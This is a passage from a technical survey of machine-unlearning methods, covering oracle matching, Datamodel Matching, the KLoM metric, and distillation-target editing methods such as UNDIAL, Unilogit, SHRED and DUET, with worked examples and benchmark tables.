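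The random teacher won the comparison with a retain score of zero. Its total of 0.406 is the average of that zero, a membership score of 0.984 and an exam score of 0.234, which is at the level of guessing. A ruined model does well on the membership test because it treats forgotten and unseen texts alike. Georgiev and colleagues make the same point about image models: a classifier that answers at random passes this kind of membership test.

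Savelli and colleagues acknowledge the loss of retained information and describe it as a trade-off. The choice of teacher probably accounts for some of it. Most of the tokens in a biography are ordinary English, such as "was born on", which a retained-only model would predict well but a random teacher trains the student to unlearn. However, the base-model teacher predicts ordinary English well, and its student still scored only 0.06 on retained texts, so the training itself must have been destructive. The two-teacher runs also used a different optimiser and ten times the learning rate of the comparison methods, so it is hard to say how much of any difference is due to the teacher.

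They also tested whether to mix the forget and retain examples or to do all the forgetting first and the repair afterwards. They conclude that mixing is consistently better, but the totals support this only for the random teacher, where mixing scored 0.406 and forgetting first scored 0.363. With the base model as teacher, forgetting first scored 0.359 and mixing scored 0.239.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives its teacher some knowledge by training it on a chosen "support set" until it reaches a target accuracy there. The higher that accuracy, the more closely the teacher's performance on the forget set matches a retrained model's. But the student's results stayed largely stable across teachers with support-set accuracies between 30% and 99%, so a moderately trained teacher was enough in that experiment.

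## Training toward the outputs of a model retrained without the data

SCRUB pushes a model away from its old outputs without giving it new ones to match, and an untrained teacher usually provides the wrong ones. Georgiev and colleagues first suppose that a developer can see a retained-only model's outputs on some inputs, but not its weights. They ask whether fine-tuning the original model toward those outputs would make the two models agree on other inputs too. For image classifiers, it largely does. But a developer who already has a retained-only model has no need to unlearn, so the second half of the method tries to predict that model's outputs without training it.

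### How oracle matching works

Oracle matching uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The developer records the retained-only model's logits for every forget example and for a random sample of retained examples, then fine-tunes a copy of the original model on this mixture. If $f_x(\theta)$ is the list of logits that a model with weights θ gives for example $x$, the loss on that example is

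$$L(x)=\lVert f_x(\theta)-f^{\text{oracle}}(x)\rVert^2$$

This is distillation with a squared error instead of the KL divergence. It is slightly stricter because adding the same number to every logit changes this loss but not the probabilities.

The loss is zero when the two models' logits agree, so every example has its own stopping point. Suppose the retained-only model gives a photograph a "dog" logit of 3 and the original model gives it 7. Training lowers the logit, in smaller steps as the gap closes. If it drops to 2.5, the error changes sign and the next step raises it. If the two models already agree on another forget example, that example produces no update. This removes the missing-targets problem, provided the targets are right.

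It also makes the method less sensitive to the learning rate. In a test on 100 similar CIFAR-10 photographs, SCRUB gave reasonable results only over a range of learning rates spanning less than a factor of ten, while oracle matching worked over a much wider range.

### Why the forget examples have to be in the mixture

Georgiev and colleagues show that matching the retained-only model on retained data alone fails in a linear model with 400 weights. They fitted the model to 100 synthetic data points, five of which were the forget set. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights with strength λ. This problem has a single best solution for the retained data, so plain training on the 95 retained points eventually reaches it without using another model's outputs. With a small λ, oracle matching reached that solution much faster, but matching the same outputs on only the retained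 points made almost no progress.

Plain training was slower because more than 99.99% of the required change in the weights lay in directions that don't affect predictions for the retained points, so only the forget points carry information about that part of the change. Plain training can move the weights in those directions only through the penalty, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. When λ was a hundred times larger, plain training became slightly faster than oracle matching.

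Those results used all the data in every step. Neural networks train on small random batches, and with batches oracle matching did better at both values of λ. For the linear model, Georgiev and colleagues prove that oracle matching's expected squared distance from the target shrinks by a constant factor per step. With plain training, this distance cannot fall faster than about $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps. In oracle matching, every example's matching error is zero at the target weights, so no batch moves the weights away from them. In plain training, the best weights are a compromise, and each batch moves the weights toward its own optimum. The proof covers only linear models, though the same effect may well help in deep networks.

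### KLoM, the divergence of margins

To test the method, Georgiev and colleagues introduced a metric called the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. Because training is random, KLoM compares two groups of models:

1. Train 100 models on the retain set alone.
2. Train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each.
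3. For an example $x$, compute the margin in all 200 models and clip any value beyond ±100.
4. Sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins and compute

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(H_{\text{retained-only}}(x)\,\|\,H_{\text{unlearned}}(x)\big)$$

A score of zero means the histograms are identical. An empty bin could make the divergence infinite, so Georgiev and colleagues assign empty bins a probability of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. KLoM is a practical version of the first section's condition with Δ and safe(F), but it compares outputs instead of weights. A classifier that answers at random scores badly because retained-only models do not answer at random.

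Because of the direction of the divergence, occasional total failures barely raise the score. Suppose unlearning works perfectly in 90 of the 100 models and fails completely in the other ten, whose margins all land in bins that no retained-only model reaches. The score is then only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 on a scale that runs to 12. The metric also doesn't capture which wrong class a model scores highest, since it uses only the margin.

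Its resolution is hard to judge. If the 20 bins cover the whole range from −100 to 100, each is ten units wide, and the histograms would miss moderate shifts because the margins in the paper's plots of single photographs span only about 10 to 20 units.

KLoM also takes a lot of computation. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) kept to 100 models per group. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used only ten models and ten bins, but still needed 10 original models, 30 retrained models for each forget set and 120 unlearned ones. Small groups also make the score noisy. If one of 100 retained-only models falls in a bin with no unlearned models, it adds about 0.07 to the score. If one of ten does, it adds about 0.9, assuming the same minimum probability applies.

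### Results on two image datasets

Georgiev and colleagues tested a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with photographs of 17 broad classes of animals. Some forget sets were random, and others were groups of similar photographs, such as dogs facing the same way, which are closer to what a real request might contain. The researchers reported the 95th percentile of KLoM, the score that 95% of examples stay below, for the forget, retain and validation sets.

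Oracle matching came close to the retained-only models on the forget, retain and validation sets with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. A model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. The older methods often did worse overall than the original model left unchanged. Plain training on the retain set did well on retained and validation photographs but hardly changed the outputs on the forget set.

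If anything, the comparison favored the older methods. For each forget set, Georgiev and colleagues searched a grid of settings for every competing method and reported the best scores. For oracle matching, they fixed most settings across forget sets and varied only the size of the retained sample and the number of epochs. *Ascent Fails to Forget* objects to choosing the best run for a particular case after seeing its evaluation.

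A retained sample of about 4% of the training data, or 2,000 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, was enough for the fine-tuned model to match a retained-only model on most retained photographs outside the sample. The match was weakest on a few per cent of the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the overfitting from the original training. A network tends to be unusually confident about photographs it trained on, so a retained-only model has this extra confidence on the whole retain set. The fine-tuned model may lose some of it on photographs outside the sample.

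A good score on the forget set shows that the training fitted its targets, since every forget photograph was in the fine-tuning mixture. New photographs that resemble the forgotten ones would be a harder test. The validation set presumably contains some, but if they are as rare there as 100 in 50,000 (0.2%), a 95th percentile could miss them all.

### The retained-only model has to come from somewhere

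The 5% figure excludes training the retained-only model, which takes one full retraining. Anyone who has done that retraining can deploy the resulting model, which matches a retained-only model better than any imitation does. Georgiev and colleagues accept this and state that oracle matching on its own is not an unlearning algorithm.

Researchers normally use a model trained only on the retained data to check another unlearning method. In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) wanted to remove the influence of a few people with unreliable labels from a model that rates how engaged someone looks on video. Vedernikov retrained the model without those people's data to measure the possible accuracy gain, then tested how much of that gain a lighter update could recover without using the retrained model. The update recovered 89.3% of the gain on one dataset and 92.5% on the other, with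 about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

Training on the retrained model's outputs is still informative as an experiment. If fine-tuning had failed even with these perfect targets, better estimates of them would not have helped. Its success suggests that methods like SCRUB are limited mostly by the lack of targets. It also shows that a network with weights close to the original's can give nearly the same outputs as a model trained only on the retained data, at least for these forget sets. But the result covers only outputs, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) warns that a few steps of fine-tuning can restore capabilities that unlearning seemed to have removed.

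The experiment also makes the remaining problem much smaller. For 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 photographs and a retained sample of 2,000, oracle matching needs the retained-only model's ten logits for each of the 2,100 photographs, or 21,000 numbers in total. A developer who could predict those numbers would not need the retained-only model.

### Predicting its outputs

Datamodel Matching gets the predictions from data attribution, the study of how training examples affect a model's outputs. A datamodel for an input $x$ takes any subset $S'$ of the training data and predicts the output on $x$ of a model trained on that subset. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2022 that a simple sum often predicts well:

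$$\hat f_x(S')=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\beta_i(x)$$

The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated effect on $x$ of having example $i$ in the training data. To predict the output without the forget set $F$, one can take the sum over the full dataset and subtract the forget set's coefficients. Georgiev and colleagues replace the full sum with the original model's actual output, which gives

$$h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

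In a hypothetical case, the forget set contains three similar photographs of a dog (A, B and C), and the retain set contains a fourth photograph of a dog (R). The classifier has only two classes.

| Photograph and class | Original logit | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Target $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "dog" | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A, "cat" | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
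| R, "dog" | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| R, "cat" | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

The original model gives A a 99.8% probability of being a dog. The two targets for A are equal, so the unlearned model should give both classes the same probability. The probability that R is a dog should fall from 98% to 88%, even though R is not in the forget set.

A developer could use $h(x)$ directly as the model's output, a variant called DM-Direct. This changes no weights, so the original model stays in use, which a privacy request may not permit. DM-Direct also produces no unlearned model to share, and it slows inference because every new input needs its own coefficients. Datamodel Matching instead computes $h$ for the forget set and the retained sample, then runs oracle matching with those values as targets.

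Subtracting the same amounts from 100 models' logits shifts their distribution without changing its width. If models trained only on the retained data disagree about a photograph more than the original models do, $h$ cannot reproduce the wider spread. This seems to have mattered little in the experiments, where Datamodel Matching did nearly as well as oracle matching with true outputs and better than all the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison.

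Oddly, Datamodel Matching produced models with 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points higher accuracy than retraining did in all nine CIFAR-10 tests. DM-Direct shows a similar gain even when the forget set is ten random photographs, and removing their influence could hardly improve a classifier that much. The gains seem more likely to come from a difference in how the models were trained or evaluated.

### Estimating the effects

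To estimate the coefficients for CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For each photograph and class, they fitted a regression that predicts a model's logit from which examples it was trained on. Each regression has 50,000 coefficients but only 20,000 observations, so it includes a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. They used the same 20,000 models for every photograph.

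The largest coefficient for a training photograph is usually its own, the memorisation score from the first section. For random forget sets, that coefficient alone was enough, because random photographs are mostly unrelated. For groups of similar photographs, leaving out the effects of one photograph on another made the predictions clearly worse, especially in the tail, and rescaling the memorisation scores did not help. In the invented example, using only A's own effect would leave the model 92% sure that A is a dog and would not change R's logits.

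Georgiev and colleagues picked the groups of similar CIFAR-10 photographs by looking for strong patterns in the datamodel coefficients. This may make the method look slightly better than it is, since the estimates are probably most reliable where the effects are strong.

A sum can also underestimate the effect of removing repeated data. Suppose the training data contains five copies of a fact, and any one of them is enough to teach it. In a random half of the data, a given copy matters only if the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16. Ignoring the penalty, the regression gives each copy a coefficient of 1/16 of the full effect. Removing all five should remove the whole effect, but the sum predicts a loss of only 5/16. A model trained toward this target would keep most of what it should forget. With two copies, the coefficients are 1/2 each and the prediction for removing both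 is correct, so the error depends on the amount of repetition. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy lowers attribution performance for language models, whose training text is highly repetitive.

### Does the cost pay for itself?

The compute figures for Datamodel Matching include only the fine-tuning. Georgiev and colleagues treat estimating the coefficients as a one-time computation to spread over many requests, and note that excluding such computation is standard in the field. As a rough check, assume that training on half the data takes half the compute of a full run and that fine-tuning takes 5%. Each request then saves 95% of the compute needed for retraining.

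| Source of the coefficients | Cost in full training runs | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 20,000 models | 10,000 | about 10,500 |
| Regression on 1,000 models | 500 | about 530 |
| TRAK | about 10 | about 11 |

Georgiev and colleagues found 1,000 models sufficient for effective unlearning. With more models, the coefficients kept predicting the effect of removing random subsets more accurately, but the improvement in KLoM levelled off. TRAK estimates the coefficients from a mathematical approximation instead of thousands of retrainings, using about a thousandth of the compute. Its predictions are less accurate and the resulting unlearning is worse, though it still beat the earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution methods require at least about as much compute as training the original model.

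So for a single request, retraining takes less compute or about the same amount, and it is exact. The table's figures for many requests include a separate retraining for each one, but a developer who receives 500 requests in a month and can wait until the end of it can handle them all with one retraining. The method has an advantage over retraining when requests are frequent and each needs a quick response.

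The coefficients must also remain valid over all those requests. Georgiev and colleagues tested one forget set at a time. They suggest handling later requests by rerunning the method on the updated model, but expect that after too many updates the model may drift so far that the coefficients need recalibrating. The break-even points for the regression are optimistic until someone measures how soon that happens.

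### How far this has got with language models

Training toward a retrained model's outputs suits language models well because the right target varies so much from one passage to the next. In a plain-language post, Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that even a model that never saw the Harry Potter books might complete a sentence from them about a man making telephone calls and shouting. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama-2-7B model retrained without TOFU's forget set gave the true answers a wide range of likelihoods.

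The main obstacle is the number of logits to predict. The method must predict ten for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but 3.2 million for a 100-token answer from a language model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. Georgiev and colleagues mention full ImageNet and language modelling as future work because predicting every logit would take too much computation. The main text of the ICLR 2025 version, titled *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*, has the same headline results and no experiment on a language model.

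Computing the sum over the forget set also requires a list of its contents. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents, including computer code and a restaurant review. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, and it does not show which documents the model learned the song from. Datamodels are meant to identify those documents, but Jha and colleagues describe using them on corpora of trillions of tokens as an open challenge.

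Lu and colleagues keep attribution but do not predict outputs. They regard datamodels, among other methods, as too computationally demanding for unlearning a language model. They train a classifier to predict which owner's data an answer came from, then use reinforcement learning to lower the classifier's score for the owner who wants to be forgotten. One example question asked which book by a fictional author best reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the true title and scored 0.9998. The retrained model gave a made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and scored 0.0061, while a broken model that only repeated the word "keen" scored 0.28. Minimising the likelihood of the answer would have favoured the broken model.

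This gives training a fixed target of zero for every forget example, but many different answers score near zero, so the target barely constrains how the model should spread its probability among them. The classifier also scores an answer by what it resembles, which may not be what caused it. If a retained-only model would give an answer resembling the forgotten owner's material because it learned the same thing from other data, this training still penalises that answer.

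*MAGIC* (2025) comes closer to simulating a language model trained only on the retained data. It predicts how one particular model would have behaved if the same training run had left out certain examples, so it doesn't need to average over the randomness of training. For a Gemma-2B model fine-tuned on instructions, its predictions of the test loss after dropping random 1% subsets correlated at 0.97 with the true values, while existing methods did no better than guessing. But a loss is one number per text, and oracle matching needs a probability for every possible next token. Random subsets also differ from most deletion requests, which tend to concern one person or book and so include many texts that repeat each other.

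## Stand-in targets built from the original model itself

Few developers have a retained-only model, and predicting what one would output takes too much computation for language models. But they do have the original model, which has learned nearly everything a retained-only model would. Several methods start from the original model's outputs, try to remove whatever came from the forget set, and train the model toward the result. To remove it, they run the model on different inputs, edit its probabilities, add an instruction to its prompt, or go back to an older copy of its weights.

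### Borrowing predictions from unseen photographs

A model that never trained on a photograph should treat it like any other new photograph. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, turn this into a target for image classifiers. Each training step of their method, ReGUn, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of forget photographs and count how many belong to each class.
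2. Draw a batch with the same class counts from held-out photographs that the original model never trained on.
3. Run the original model on the held-out batch and average its probabilities into a single distribution, $q$.
4. Train the student toward $q$ on every forget photograph in the batch, using the forward KL divergence, and toward the true labels on a batch of retained photographs.

Every forget photograph in the batch gets the same $q$. For a random forget set, $q$ is close to uniform, though Mirlach and colleagues stress that it is not a uniform distribution. In a batch of 128 random CIFAR-10 photographs, each of the ten classes makes up about a tenth, so the target for a forgotten dog is roughly 10% "dog". A retained-only model would confidently recognise most of those dogs. If the student ends up near a retained-only model, it must be because training stops well short of the target,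 with the true labels on retained photographs pulling the other way.

The clearest results come from forgetting a random 10% of the training photographs in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The attack scores below are the chance that a membership attack ranks a forget photograph above an unseen one, so 50% is equivalent to random guessing. A score well below 50% also reveals the deletion, because an attacker can reverse the ranking.

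| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Likelihood-ratio attack | Loss-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 61.0% | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Retained-only | 59.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| ReGUn | 63.3% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 45.5% |
| Untrained teacher | 61.1% | 55.7% | 28.2% | 31.6% |

ReGUn matches retraining well on the likelihood-ratio attack but less well on the simpler attack, and it lowers test accuracy by more than six points. When only 1% of the photographs had to be forgotten, it reduced forget accuracy too far, to 52.9% compared with 61.5% for retraining, and another method came closer to retraining on average. On CIFAR-10, ReGUn had the smallest average gap to retraining for forget sets of 1% and 50%, and the second smallest for 10%.

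Mirlach and colleagues also built $q$ with a real retained-only model in place of the original. This made almost no difference, and on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% forgotten the average gap was 3.0 points either way. To explain this, they measured how much the two teachers disagree. The teachers disagreed 3.9 times as much on single forget photographs as on single held-out ones, and averaging over a batch removed about 90% of the held-out disagreement. So for random forget sets, the target hardly depends on the forget data, even though it comes from a model that trained on them. But almost any teacher would give similar averages over a hundred or so mixed photographs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that $q$ resembles a retained-only model's output on the forget photograph itself, and the arithmetic above suggests that it usually doesn't.

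The independence also fails when the forget set is a whole class. The original model recognises held-out photographs of that class because it learned the class from the forget set, so $q$ still contains knowledge of the class. Mirlach and colleagues found that a teacher trained only on the retained data gives a better target in that case.

The method needs little held-out data. On Tiny-ImageNet, it kept most of its benefit with only 1% of the held-out set, about 90 photographs.

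### Lowering the memorised answer

The more common approach is to run the original model on the forget data and edit the output. *RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni) does this for classifiers by setting the correct class's probability to zero and dividing that probability equally among the other classes. This suits the removal of a whole class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 82% to zero, and its accuracy on the other classes was 66.5%, against 66.3% after retraining. Zero is the wrong target for individual photographs, because a model trained only on the retained data can classify most of them correctly from what it learned from other photographs. When Kumar and colleagues used this method to make a CIFAR-10 model forget 500 random photographs, the model's test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 82.5%.

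Language models need such a target at every token position in the forget text. Four methods build it in different ways.

**UNDIAL**, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the forget text, then converts the logits to probabilities. The subtraction divides that token's odds by $e^{\gamma}$. With γ = 3, a probability of 80% falls to 17%, but one of 99.9% falls only to 98%, so a constant that suits a partly memorised token has almost no effect on a thoroughly memorised one.

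**RKLD** doesn't need to know which token to lower. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, call it RKLU, the same name that Kumar and colleagues use for their classifier method, so the older name is clearer. The developer first trains a copy of the original model further on the forget set. Wherever this strengthened copy's logits $h_s$ exceed the original's $h_o$, the target subtracts a multiple of the excess:

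$$h_{\text{target}}=h_o-\alpha\,\max(0,\;h_s-h_o)$$

The subtraction can also lower the scores of synonyms and related answers, since extra training on the forget set may raise those scores too. But the developer has to make a model that remembers the forget data even better than the original does. Dong and colleagues warn about such models, which would expose the forget data if they leaked.

**Unilogit**, from Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), removes the need to choose γ. It sets the memorised token's probability to $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and scales up the other tokens' probabilities in proportion. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the memorised token gets about 0.003%. Unilogit also recomputes the target from the current student at every step, on the theory that a student moving towards the retained-only model is a better basis for the target than the original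 model.

**SHRED**, from Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), edits only some positions, since a model trained only on the retained data would still predict the ordinary English in a forget text. It ranks the positions by the probability the original model gives the actual next token. In the lower half, where names and dates tend to be, it sets that token's probability to zero. At the other positions, the target is the original model's output. A second version, meant for facts that people might reword, also zeroes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

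The loss in *SHRED* can't be complete as written. It compares the student and the target only over the target's most likely tokens, which exclude the zeroed token. The student starts as a copy of the original model, so it matches the target exactly over those tokens, and the loss is zero before training begins. The model does change in the reported results, so the code presumably counts the zeroed token on the student's side.

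### A worked example

Suppose a forget document says that an author's father was a doctor, and the original model completes "Her father was a" with one of four words. All the probabilities in this example are invented, including the retained-only ones. Lowering the logit of "doctor" by γ = 3 multiplies its 0.80 by $e^{-3}$, giving 0.040. The four numbers then add up to 0.240, and dividing each by that total gives the UNDIAL row. For RKLD, the example assumes that the strengthened copy raises the logit of "doctor" by 1 and that of "physician" by 0.5, with α = 3.

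| Distribution | doctor | physician | teacher | farmer | KL, retained-only first | KL, retained-only second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained-only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| UNDIAL | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| RKLD | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Unilogit | 0.00003 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 1.24 |
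| SHRED, answer only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | infinite | 1.24 |
| SHRED, wider version | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | infinite | 0.29 |

UNDIAL's target gives "doctor" nearly the right probability, but it still differs from the retained-only model by half a nat or more because most of the probability removed from "doctor" goes to "physician". A student that matched this target would usually give the true answer in another word. "Physician" ranked second only because the original model had learned about a doctor from the forget document. Lowering the probability of "doctor" leaves the other tokens in the same order, and that order still reflects the forget data.

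With these numbers, the Unilogit target is further from the retained-only model than the unedited original is, in both directions. The retained-only model gives "doctor" 20% because doctor is a common occupation, and a target near zero removes that probability as if all of it were memorised. RKLD does best here, but only under the assumption that its strengthened copy also raises "physician". If only "doctor" rose, RKLD's result would match UNDIAL's.

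### Why some of these methods reverse the divergence

RKLD and Unilogit train with the reverse KL divergence, which takes the student's distribution first. UNDIAL and SHRED use the forward one. (UNDIAL's loss is a cross-entropy, which differs from the forward divergence only by a constant.)

The reverse divergence suits a target with one very unlikely token because it weights each token by the student's probability. If the student still gives "doctor" a probability of 0.80 and the Unilogit target gives it 0.00003, the reverse divergence is 7.8 nats and the forward divergence is 1.6. The difference matters more near the end of training. When the student has reduced "doctor" to 0.05, the forward divergence is 0.05 nats but the reverse is still 0.32, so there is more pressure to reduce the probability further. In a test on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, Vasilev and colleagues found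 that the reverse divergence gave clearly better forgetting for the same retained performance, though they note that it can make generated text less varied. It also cannot be used when the target probability is exactly zero, because it would be infinite.

In Unilogit's case, the reverse divergence has a further consequence. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the memorised token and $u=1/|V|$. The target keeps the student's own proportions among all the other tokens, so their individual probabilities cancel and the loss at that position becomes

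$$p\ln\frac{p}{u}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-u}$$

This leaves only $p$ to correct, because the target divides the freed probability among the other tokens in the student's current proportions. At a single position, the update points in the same direction as gradient ascent and shrinks to zero as $p$ reaches $u$. Unilogit therefore adds the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks, but it uses the same one for every token, whether an author's name or the word "the". Vasilev and colleagues list this equal treatment as a limitation.

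Training a student model harder toward a target helps only if the target is right. In the example, a student trained hard toward the target in the Unilogit row would end up giving "physician" a probability of 0.60.

### How near the edited targets come

Vasilev and colleagues computed the KL divergence between each method's targets and the outputs of a retained-only model on 100 forget samples from MUSE-News. The retained-only model, which comes with the benchmark, is a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the retain set alone. It had not seen the forget articles, because everything in MUSE-News appeared after Llama 2 7B, the model they fine-tuned, was trained. UNDIAL's targets were apparently no closer to the retained-only model than the original model's unedited outputs were, and lowering γ only brought them back to that level. Unilogit's targets moved closer during training and ended much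 closer than the unedited outputs. Its final outputs were also closer to the retained-only model than those of UNDIAL or negative preference optimisation.

This supports the moving target, but Unilogit's late targets are mostly copies of the student, so their closeness comes largely from the training and doesn't show that the edit itself is accurate. Dong and colleagues also tracked distances from MUSE's reference models during training. They found that gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation diverged while UNDIAL settled at a stable distance, though a stable endpoint can still be wrong.

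The same models look less impressive on MUSE's behavioural tests, as Vasilev and colleagues report them:

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget text | Forget questions | Retained questions | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retained-only | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0 |
| RKLD | 48.0 | 55.0 | 50.4 | −99.8 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 48.6 | −99.8 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 | −99.8 |

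The first three columns measure word overlap with the true text or answers. Privacy leakage is zero when a membership attack works equally well on the unlearned and retained-only models, and values near −100 mean that the forget text is still recognizable as training data. Unilogit closed only about a third of the gap between the original and retained-only models' scores on forget questions, and none of the three methods changed the leakage score noticeably. With a much higher learning rate, UNDIAL's score on forget questions fell to 18.7, below the retained-only model's, but its score on retained questions fell to 26.5 and leakage was still −96.9.

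The edits can do much more damage when there is no retain set to train on. RWKU, another benchmark, tests what Llama 3.1 8B learned about famous people in its original training. In Vasilev and colleagues' runs, RKLD reduced the score on the targeted people from 68.4 to 28.1, but the score on related knowledge also fell, from 77.5 to 33.4. Unilogit's scores were 20.4 and 65.7. UNDIAL forgot much less, with a lowest target score of 56.9. RWKU has no model trained only on retained data, so these figures don't measure how closely the unlearned models match one. The competing methods might also have done better if their own inventors had tuned them.

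UNDIAL performed better in its inventors' own tests, which used GPT-Neo, a small language model, and 15,000 passages that people can extract from it. With γ = 10, a score for overlap between the model's continuations and the memorised text fell from 0.202 to 0.019. A score for writing quality fell from 0.718 to 0.450, which is a real loss, but under negative preference optimisation the quality score had dropped to 0.026 by the time the overlap score reached 0.038.

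SHRED came closest to retraining on several measures. Hubble is a benchmark with 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without the test material. On its biographical facts, SHRED reduced verbatim recall from 1.000 to 0.113, against 0.119 for the retained-only model, with almost no change in general knowledge. On MUSE-News, its verbatim recall was 0.202, against 0.208 for the retained-only model, and its leakage score was −12.2. However, it scored only 0.389 on questions about the retained data, while the retained-only model scored 0.550.

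### What takes the answer's place

One TOFU question asks for the birth date of an invented author, Rajeev Majumdar. The true answer is 9 June 1951. Hu and colleagues show how several models answer:

- The retained-only model guesses 12 August 1971.
- A model trained to prefer refusals declines to provide the information.
- SHRED answers that "the celebrated Author" was born on 25 March 1951.

Hu and colleagues classify SHRED's answer as an invention, like the retained-only model's. It has that form, but the year is correct and a generic phrase has replaced the name. The correct year may be luck, but the method suggests a likely explanation. SHRED makes each token less likely after the true words that precede it, so it makes "1951" less likely after "June 9". Once the student has written "March 25", it is in a context that training never covered, and it may still recall the year. The generic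 phrase probably appeared because the name was one of the less predictable tokens, so training pushed the student toward whatever else could begin the sentence.

SHRED also shows how a model can improve by departing from the reference. Fine-tuning on TOFU's invented authors had made the models worse at questions about real ones. Asked who wrote *Train to Pakistan*, both the original and the retained-only model gave a wrong name, while SHRED correctly answered Khushwant Singh. Its average probability for correct answers about real authors was 0.25, against 0.07 for the retained-only model. For the retained invented authors, that probability fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Hu and colleagues count the recovered knowledge as a benefit, and it does help users, but both changes are errors if the goal is to match a retained-only model.

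Hu and colleagues then ran a relearning test on 40 forget examples. The average probability of the correct answers rose by 0.05 in the retained-only model, 0.15 after SHRED and 0.47 after negative preference optimisation. SHRED had therefore left some knowledge that didn't show in the model's outputs, but much less than negative preference optimisation had.

### A prompt that feigns ignorance

A chat model will often act as if it lacks some knowledge when told to. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can remove it gets the knowledge back. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains the model to behave the same way without the instruction.

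The teacher is the original model with a prefix, such as one stating that it has unlearned the Harry Potter books and should respond as if it never knew about them. The student is the same model without the prefix. For each question $x$, the method finds the $K$ tokens with the highest logits in the teacher's output and trains the student to reproduce them:

$$L(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}\ell\big(g^{i}_{\text{student}}(x),\;g^{i}_{\text{teacher}}(\text{prefix}+x)\big)$$

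Here $g^i$ is the logit for token $i$, and $\ell$ is a Huber loss, which grows like a squared error for small gaps and more slowly for large ones. The same loss applies to retained questions. The prefix shouldn't affect the teacher's answers to those questions, so they also serve as targets, including any side effects of the prefix.

DUET trains on questions alone, without the forbidden answers. To make a model forget Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about the books and 100 on unrelated subjects, then tested on an expanded set of 500. They also tested DUET on cybersecurity and biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using 200 training questions for each. They report that DUET matches or beats existing methods on forgetting, with negligible harm to the rest of the model and orders of magnitude less training data.

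Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's logits for the start of an answer before and after training. Before training, the ten highest belonged to Harry Potter terms and words that begin an affirmative reply. Afterwards, words like "Unfortunately" and "None" ranked highest, and the Harry Potter terms had left the top ten. The student learned to refuse because its teacher refuses. Zhong and colleagues want this because they consider a clear refusal better than a made-up answer, but a model trained only on the retained data would often guess.

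The target also depends on the forget data, because the teacher has to recognise that a question is about Harry Potter before it can answer as if it doesn't know the series. When a question is about a minor character and doesn't mention the series, only a model that has learned who the character is can tell that the instruction applies. A student that refuses such questions shows that it knows the character, while a retained-only model might take him for a real person and make up a career for him.

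The loss also leaves some of the old answers alone, because it covers only the teacher's top tokens. A Harry Potter term outside that list is not pushed down directly, though other words rise above it. And because the method trains the logits for a question rather than a refusal word by word, it gives the model little direct guidance when an attacker has already written the start of its answer. Whether this matters in practice is an empirical question, and Zhong and colleagues do report tests against adversarial prompts.

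### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

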